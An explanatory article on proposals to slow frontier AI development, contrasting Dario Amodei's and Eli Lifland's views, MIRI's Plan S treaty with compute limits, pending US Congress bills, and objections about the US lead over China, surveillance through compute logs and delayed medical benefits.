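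Amodei and Lifland's first serious disagreement is over whether the United States can make AI safe enough by slowing down if China does not. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and Lifland takes him to imply that a domestic slowdown is probably enough. Amodei never says this outright, and his September plan included coordination with China. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so China would have to slow down too.

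Amodei and Lifland disagree about how long alignment will take. Amodei expects a great deal from an extra year or two, while Lifland doesn't think researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. But Amodei's own figures make a purely domestic slowdown look difficult. Parekh reports that Amodei puts the US lead over China at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. An extra year or two would use up that lead unless the slowdown also held China back or stricter limits on chip exports widened the lead.

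The other disagreement is about whether to pause now. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expects great benefits from AI, and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. He would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing. Amodei also wants development to go slower than full speed, but the two disagree over whether it should continue while people work out the safeguards.

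Amodei and Lifland also disagree about the best way to slow down. Amodei would block models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety has improved to match. Lifland prefers to cap the compute for AI research, because nobody yet knows how to judge reliably whether safety has improved enough.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer far too small. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of models would lie between the start of full self-improvement and a critical level of capability, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he would stop the car. He had thought Amodei wanted to slow down to about 50, but changed that figure to 85 after reading about the 14 days.

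### A treaty to stop

Plan S, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would halt progress toward superintelligence worldwide until people could continue safely. Under its 2025 draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would impose the halt without waiting for a company to cross a threshold, while keeping today's safe uses of AI available.

The draft would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Countries would track AI chips and monitor any cluster equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 data-center chips. Inspectors could then check that nobody was secretly exceeding the training limit.

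A limit on training wouldn't stay effective by itself, because better methods get more out of the same compute. If methods became three times as efficient each year, then after three years a run of 10^24 operations could do what once took 27 times as many. The draft therefore also bans research that leads toward superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. That ban is much harder to enforce than the limit on chips, because researchers can develop ideas without a data center.

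MIRI acknowledged that there was no political will for such a treaty. Lifland would welcome either Plan S or Plan A as the result of his negotiations, so a pause could be a first step toward either.

### The bills in Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals that members of the US Congress had put forward by December 4, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of frontier AI and let the government block dangerous models. They would not override stricter state laws.

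Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That requirement might not restrain self-improvement much, since a company can use a model for research without releasing it.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to third parties. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they wouldn't apply until mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace human AI researchers before then, in 2027. They think the government could require a slowdown with almost no preparation,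 although preparing would make it cheaper and more effective.

The table compares the main proposals. The delays are the AI Futures Project's estimates.

| Proposal | Trigger | What it restricts | Who checks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's threshold | Progress at twice the old pace | Nothing directly, but calls for more security and monitoring | Anthropic, with outside reviewers | Staff and compute |
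| Amodei's waiting period | Each significantly more capable model | Use of that model in capability research for 60 to 90 days | A government agency | About 2 months' delay to fully automated AI research |
| 15% cap | A start date | Compute for capability research | Independent auditors | About a year's delay to an intelligence explosion |
| 1% monthly risk limit | A risk estimate above the limit | Whatever makes the risk too high | Independent risk assessors | Depends on the estimates |
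| Plan S | A treaty | Large training runs and research toward superintelligence | International inspectors | The benefits of stronger AI for as long as the halt lasts |
| SAFE AI Act | A regulator's decision | The growth of capabilities | Government evaluators | Depends on the limit |

### The case against, and the replies

Any slowdown that binds only American companies could cause the United States to lose its lead. If that lead is 6 to 12 months, the year of delay caused by the 15% cap could erase it. A government that believes the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest may consider losing the lead more dangerous than misalignment.

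Lifland and colleagues reply that Chinese developers learn from American ones. They train their models on US models' answers, a method called distillation, and can steal algorithms and weights. If US models improved more slowly, there would be less to copy or steal. This reduces the loss but doesn't remove it, because Chinese companies also have capable researchers. That is also a reason to treat a domestic slowdown as an opening offer, with a clear point at which the United States would speed up again.

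Monitoring compute would give governments new power. The logs that Larsen and Dean propose would record who used which model, and some would include transcripts. A government with access to them could learn what its critics had asked an AI system. Plan S would apply to more organizations, since a university or a small company can own more than 16 advanced chips.

The 15% plan guards against this to some extent, because the public would see only totals and an independent auditor, not the government, would inspect the logs. Companies also already keep extensive records, and Anthropic plans to log its own AI development in far more detail, whatever the law requires. But the auditor's independence would depend on the law that protects it. A cautious version of the plan would bar the government from demanding the logs for any other purpose and would leave customers' conversations out of them.

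If advanced AI would save lives, delaying it would also lead to more deaths. Amodei hopes for cures for most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and says his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A halt lasting decades could deprive several generations of such cures.

The shorter delays would have much smaller downsides, and a compute cap would also have benefits. In an illustration from Larsen and Dean, cutting capability research to 19% of compute raises the share for customers from 19% to 51%. Hospitals and laboratories could then use far more of the existing AI while they waited longer for the next model. Whether this makes up for the wait depends on whether they need better AI or just more of it.

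The hardest objection to answer about the 1% risk limit is that no assessor can tell a 1% monthly risk from a 3% one, and the published estimates differ by far more than that. Lifland and colleagues concede that such assessments are subjective and that an incompetent or malicious government could misuse them. Such a government could shut down a company it disliked or approve one it favored. Amodei's thresholds raise a similar problem, because someone has to decide whether a model's safety has kept up with its capabilities. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which tests would show this.

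Amodei would guard against arbitrary decisions with a well-defined administrative process. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgments at present, but he still wants the government to have the power to block a model, because he trusts companies even less to judge their own risks. For now, he would limit what auditors can count, such as hours of chip use. A count is harder to manipulate than a risk estimate, but it is a weaker measure of danger. A company could stay under the 15% cap and still make a dangerous breakthrough, while a more careful rival had to stop harmless work.
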